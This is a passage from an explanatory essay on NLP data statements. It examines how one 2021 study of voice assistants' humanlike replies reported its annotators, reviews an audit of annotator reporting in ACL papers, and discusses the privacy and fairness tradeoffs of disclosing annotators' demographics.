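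| Limitations | Difficulties that the creators could not resolve | 2021 |
| Metadata | Links to the licence, guidelines, agreement figures and known errors | 2021 |
| Disclosure and ethical review | Funding, consent, pay and conflicts of interest | 2021 |
| Distribution | How others can obtain the data | 2024 |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the data | 2024 |
| Other | Anything relevant that fits nowhere else | 2018 |
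| Glossary | Definitions of technical terms | 2021 |

Both later guides tell researchers to state when a fact is unknown. Readers can then distinguish a fact that nobody recorded from one that the researchers thought unimportant.

### What the schema asks about annotators

The 2018 schema covered annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. The 2021 version replaced "native language" with two items (first languages and proficiency in the language of the data) and added the number of annotators. The 2024 list is the same.

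Bender and Friedman included annotators in the data statement because annotators' backgrounds affect how they perceive language. The later guides add practical reasons. Researchers who know whose language is in a dataset can hire annotators with similar backgrounds or, if they can't, write guidelines that allow for the differences. People who reuse the labels can judge whether the annotators suit their purpose.

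The advice to match annotators to speakers is hard to apply to an assistant's replies, because a program has no age or first language. Matching annotators to the assistant's users is probably more useful, since humanness labels matter mainly as evidence of users' impressions.

The schema also covers the people who wrote the guidelines, whose oversights careful annotators will reproduce.

None of the three versions lists annotators' opinions, but one of the two sample statements in the 2018 paper includes something close to them. It describes about 19,000 tweets, some of them hateful, labeled by 1,065 crowdworkers and 16 experts. The statement mentions that the researchers chose the experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism. It also lists the experts' native languages. Only one of the 16 was a native English speaker, although all the tweets were in English.

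Even this sample has gaps. According to the statement, only the crowdworkers' countries of residence were known. It lists 14 of the experts under three social classes but doesn't mention the other two experts.

### The 2021 statement, field by field

Abercrombie and colleagues were writing in spring 2021, when only the 2018 schema had been published. Their data statement for the assistants' replies has eight short entries.

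The data statement gives the language only as "English", but the schema asks for the variety. All three assistants had regional settings, and an assistant set to British English might use idioms that one set to American English wouldn't.

The data statement for the assistants' replies gives the author demographic as "worldwide anonymous internet users". This was probably copied by mistake from the paper's other data statement, which covers reviews and forum posts, where the description is accurate. Amazon, Google and Apple's software produced the replies, and the companies' employees probably wrote many of them. Anonymous internet users may have written the text in the 40 replies that were search results, but those are 13% of the total.

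According to the guides, synthetic text is text produced by an algorithm rather than a person. If a dataset consists entirely of such text, its creators should describe the people whose writing trained the algorithm, if they can. This instruction suits ChatGPT better than the Siri of 2021. When an employee writes a joke and a program selects when to tell it, the joke has a human author, but only the company could describe that person.

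The data provenance entry names the three assistants but not the date, device, software version or voice. Companies update assistants without notice, so another team asking the same questions a year later might get different replies.

**Age, gender and ethnicity.** The data statement clearly lists the two annotators as 29 and 31 years old, both female and both white. It leaves out whether the annotators described themselves in these terms or the researchers chose the terms for them. According to the guides, a data statement should include this information, and researchers should avoid guessing gender from names.

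The entry under "L1 language(s)" is "Both fluent in English and Spanish", which doesn't show which language each woman learnt first. Both might have grown up bilingual, or one might have learnt English first and the other Spanish. The omission is partly due to the 2018 schema, which had a field for native language but none for proficiency, so researchers who wanted to report fluency had nowhere else to put it.

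The training entry lists the two women's PhD fields, both of which involve AI. It may be the most useful entry for understanding a humanness label, but it doesn't show whether either woman thought machines could have feelings. One could believe that only living things can be sentient while the other thinks the question is open. The entry also leaves out whether they practised with the guidelines before they started labelling.

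Neither the data statement nor the rest of the paper reports socioeconomic status or the guideline writers' demographics. The statement also omits some information that appears in the body of the paper, such as the reason for choosing these questions.

### A fuller version

The version below uses only facts from the paper. "Unknown" means the paper doesn't give the fact. The researchers could probably fill in many of these entries, though not the ones about the companies' writers.

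| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often three voice assistants' replies display humanness |
| Texts | 300 replies. Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri each answered the same 100 personal questions, selected from PersonaChat |
| Language variety | English. Regional variety and assistants' settings: unknown |
| Who produced the replies | Software from Amazon, Google and Apple. Number and demographics of the people who wrote scripted replies or training text: unknown. Authors of the text in about 40 search results: unknown |
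| Who wrote the questions | Crowdworkers. Demographics: unknown |
| Situation | Single questions with no earlier conversation. Date, devices, software versions and voices: unknown |
| Annotators | Two researchers. Pay, and any role in designing the study: unknown |
| Guideline writers | Adapted from *Living Machines* by the research team. Demographics: unknown |
| Age | Both between 25 and 34 |
| Gender | Both women. Whether self-described: unknown |
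| Ethnicity | Both white. Whether self-described: unknown |
| Socioeconomic status | Unknown |
| First languages | Unknown |
| Proficiency | Both fluent in English and Spanish. How assessed: unknown |
| Dialects | Unknown |
| Relevant training | Both PhD candidates in fields related to AI. Practice with the guidelines: unknown |
| Use of assistants and views about them | Unknown |
| Agreement | Cohen's kappa of 0.67 overall. How the team combined the two sets of labels: unknown |
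| Limitations | The annotators share a gender, an ethnicity and two languages, so their labels cannot show whether people with other backgrounds would have labelled differently |

The row on views about assistants is an addition to the schema, under "Other". Three short questions would probably be enough: how often the annotator uses an assistant, whether she thinks a machine could have feelings, and whether she likes assistants to sound human. Her answers might explain more about how she applies this label than her age or ethnicity would, and they are less likely to reveal who she is.

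### How often do papers report such facts?

The 2021 statement is unusually full for its field. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading professional body for research on computers and language. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 phrases such as "human evaluation", then used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract what each paper reported from its full text. Their data cover 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers but exclude workshop papers, such as the 2021 study.

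Recruitment was reported for 90.4% of tasks, language proficiency for 24.0%, annotator training for 18.7%, gender for 6.2% (165 tasks) and age for 5.4% (144 tasks). The gender and age rates are calculated from counts in the paper's appendix, because its main text gives no overall rates for them.

| What the paper reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
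| Where annotators came from, such as crowdwork | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Whether they were paid | 37% | 63% | 56% |
| Full guidelines | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% | 24% |
| Training for the task | 13% | 21% | 19% |
| Country of residence | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| Age | 1% | 7% | 5% |
| Country of origin | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Only 8 of the 766 tasks from 2018 to 2021 reported the annotators' gender. Bender and Friedman had imagined that "Data Statement" would be an expected heading in research papers by 2022.

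Some of the audit's higher figures overstate how much papers disclose about their annotators. It counts expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but this includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini judged to need no special knowledge, whether or not the paper described the annotators. If those are not counted as reported, the figure falls to 47% of all tasks. The audit also counts education as reported for 40% of tasks, but Gemini's instructions were to count it whenever a paper called its annotators experts, which was the case for 855 tasks. If Gemini followed this rule, only 209 other tasks, or 8% of the total, came with any information about education.

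The figure for language proficiency can also include papers that don't disclose annotators' first languages. The audit has one field for proficiency, with values such as "native", "non-native" and "mixed". Its instructions class annotators as non-native if a paper describes them as "fluent" without calling them native speakers. The 2021 statement has "fluent" under a heading for first languages, so the women could be classed as native or non-native. Either way, the audit would record proficiency as reported, but readers still wouldn't know the women's first languages.

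Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with labels that people had agreed on for a separate set of papers, and its answers on gender were wrong for about 2 of 64 tasks. The same error rate across the full collection would mean about 83 wrong answers, half as many as the 165 tasks counted as reporting gender. If all the errors went in one direction, the true share of tasks reporting gender could be as low as 3% or as high as 9%. The researchers also warn that papers with annotation in the title or abstract may report it more carefully than others, so their figures may overstate how well the field reports it.

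Their account of their own annotators shows how easy it is to omit such facts. It covers 12 people, 5 women and 7 men, and gives their academic positions, some countries of origin and their fluency in English, but not their ages or first languages.

### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022 the ACL introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. To see whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

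reportage score = details reported / details that apply to the task

The second number varies because some details don't apply to every task. For example, a task with a single annotator can't have an agreement figure. They then fitted a line to the scores that could change in 2022 in two ways:

expected score = starting level + yearly trend + jump in 2022 + change in the yearly trend after 2022

Scores were already rising steadily before the checklist. They stepped up modestly in 2022, but there is no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and they rose more slowly afterward. The big differences between the two periods in the table are consistent with this, since much of the increase could have come from the earlier trend.

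This doesn't show that the checklist failed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that it may have formalised habits researchers were already adopting, partly because NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. They also found that reporting at the three largest conferences became more alike after 2022, as ACL and NAACL caught up with EMNLP, so the checklist may have helped to standardise it.

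The method is also limited because it covers only four years on each side of the change and the conferences adopted the checklist at different times. A straight line is a demanding comparison, because a score that can't exceed 1 has to level off eventually.

A more basic limitation is that the score counts annotators' gender, age, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation only for tasks about subjective or social language, such as hate speech and humour. Only about a fifth of the papers dealt with such topics. If all the remaining papers had begun to report their annotators' gender in 2022, the average score wouldn't have changed. A study of chatbots' replies could easily fall into the audit's category for open-ended generation, where these details don't count.

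### Weaker reporting when people evaluate a model

About half of the tasks in the audit involved evaluating a model's output, which includes labeling an assistant's replies. Throughout the period, papers reported less about these tasks than about tasks for building a dataset. They more often left out who the annotators were, whether they were paid or trained, and how the researchers checked the annotators' work.

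The number of evaluation tasks grew quickly after 2022, which could have lowered the average score and hidden an effect of the checklist. But scores levelled off at about the same time for both kinds of task, so the growth can't be the whole explanation.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that authors may often label their own models' outputs without saying so. That would matter for humanness labels, because someone who hopes to show that a chatbot has become less humanlike may be less inclined to label its outputs humanlike. Dataset papers probably also disclose more about annotators because the labels are their main product, while in many other papers an evaluation fills one table near the end.

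Larger organisations don't necessarily disclose more. The audit's example of thorough reporting is *Improving the detection of multilingual online attacks with rich social media data from Singapore* (2023), by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, who hired 14 annotators through a freelancing website. They report the annotators' nationality, ethnicity, gender, age band and proficiency in several languages. Ibrahim and colleagues, who tested humanlike behaviours in models from several leading companies, give none of these details for their 37 professional annotators.

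Under the schema, researchers who use a model to label data should report, as far as possible, the demographics of the people who produced its training data. This is hardly feasible for a model trained on much of the internet. Kunilovskaya and colleagues instead recommend reporting the model's exact version, its prompts and settings, and how the researchers validated its labels. Validation usually means comparing the model's labels with those of human annotators, so the statement should also describe the annotators' backgrounds.

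### Two annotators are easy to recognise

Fuller disclosure reduces annotators' privacy, especially in small teams. A colleague could probably identify an annotator described as a 31-year-old white woman who speaks Spanish and is doing a PhD in philosophy and emotion AI, and might then read the published labels as her personal opinions.

Both later guides tell researchers to describe annotators as a group rather than individually, and to use ranges when the group is small. Ranges help a little, so the fuller version above gives "between 25 and 34". Describing annotators as a group helps only if they differ. "One woman and one man" doesn't reveal which of them did what, but "both women" reveals each person's gender just as separate entries would.

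Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators for permission to collect and publish such facts. A student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor, so annotators should be free to answer "prefer not to say". The Singapore study reports that one of its 14 annotators declined to give a nationality and one declined to give an ethnicity, and its data statement is still useful without those answers.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also caution researchers against collecting sensitive facts that are unnecessary or unsafe to hold just to meet demands for demographic information. In some countries, a record that an annotator is gay or belongs to a religious minority could put that person in danger.

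### Categories that don't fit

The schema calls for locally appropriate categories, and McMillan-Major and Bender think the community itself should choose them. "White" and "Black" are familiar categories in the US but would be of little use for describing annotators in Indonesia.

In the Singapore study, annotators could describe their ethnicity in their own words. Two wrote Chinese, two Malay, two Gorontalo and two Asian. One each wrote Minang, Javanese, from Flores, from Sumatra and mixed, and one declined to answer. These answers probably fit the people better than a fixed list would have, but a fixed list would make comparison easier. "Asian" could describe everyone in the other named groups, and groups of one or two are too small to compare.

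One compromise is to ask an open question, group the answers, and publish the rule used to group them. According to the guides, a data statement should also give the date of annotation, because the meaning of a category can change over time.

### From group totals to individual labels

A statement can describe every annotator accurately and still reveal nothing about whether their backgrounds affected the labels. The Singapore team had ten women and four men. Suppose that a team like this labels assistants' replies, that everyone labels the same number, and that 30% of all the labels are "humanlike". Then:

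(10 × women's rate + 4 × men's rate) / 14 = 30%

The overall rate would be 30% if women and men both had a rate of 30%, if women's rate were 42% and men's were zero, or if women's were 2% and men's were 100%. Other researchers need more than totals to narrow down these possibilities.

| What researchers release | What others can learn | Risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals and final labels | Who took part, but not how they labelled | Low for a large team, high for two people |
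| Each annotator's labels under an arbitrary number | How much individuals differ | Low, unless someone can link a number to a person |
| Average rate and spread for each group | Whether groups differ by more than individuals do | Low if the groups are large |
| Each annotator's labels and demographics | All of the above, and differences on particular replies | Highest |

Publishing each label with an arbitrary number that identifies its annotator is a good minimum. These numbers don't reveal any effect of gender, but they show whether one annotator said "yes" twice as often as another and which replies they disagreed on. For the 2021 study, publishing the two sets of labels in separate columns would also show how the researchers combined them.

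Linking each annotator's labels to their demographics allows the most research. Orlikowski and colleagues could compare demographics with individual habits only because they had linked data for 2,614 people. But linking goes against the guides' advice not to attach demographics to individuals, and removing names doesn't protect annotators enough. Some of the 2,614 had a unique combination of age, gender, race and education, so anyone who knew those four facts about one of them could have found all of that person's labels.

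The third option avoids most of this risk. A team with 60 women and 60 men could publish each group's average rate of answering "humanlike" and the standard deviation of its members' rates. Other researchers could then test whether the groups differ without seeing anyone's labels. This wouldn't protect people in very small groups, because two people's rates can be calculated from their average and standard deviation.

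### Disclosure doesn't balance a team

Bender and Friedman acknowledge that data statements alone don't solve bias. They compare data statements to accessible workplace technology, which disabled people need but which helps them only if an employer hires them.

In the Singapore study, the comments came from Singapore, but eleven of the annotators were Indonesian and two were Malaysian, so at most one could have been Singaporean. Disclosing this lets readers allow for it when they interpret the labels, but it doesn't change the labels themselves.

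A data statement sometimes lets researchers correct for a gender imbalance among annotators. If it reports ten women and four men, researchers who have each annotator's labels can give a man's labels 2.5 times the weight of a woman's, so that both groups count equally. The weighted result depends heavily on four men, any of whom may be unusually strict. Weighting can't correct the imbalance in a team of two women, because there are no men's labels to weight.

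Requiring data statements could make datasets less diverse. Bender and Friedman imagine the ACL making the statements compulsory in 2028. In their scenario, conferences reject papers from parts of the world that are already under-represented because their statements are incomplete, while other researchers reuse old datasets, whose statements they can copy, instead of making new ones. Bender and Friedman recommend mentoring for authors, and wide voluntary use before any standard is set. They estimate that writing a statement takes two or three hours once the facts are available, though collecting the facts can take much longer.

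Data statements may help most by letting researchers combine many small studies. Bender and Friedman point to medicine, where a single trial is often too small to show whether a treatment works differently for different groups, but several trials may together be large enough if they all report who took part. Studies of humanness labels could be combined in the same way. Under the assumptions by which a single study needs 63 women and 63 men, 63 studies with one woman and one man each would provide about as much information about the gap between women's and men's labels. Each study would have to report only how many more replies the woman labelled as humanlike than the man did. The studies would also need to apply the same definition of humanness to similar replies, which studies have rarely done so far.
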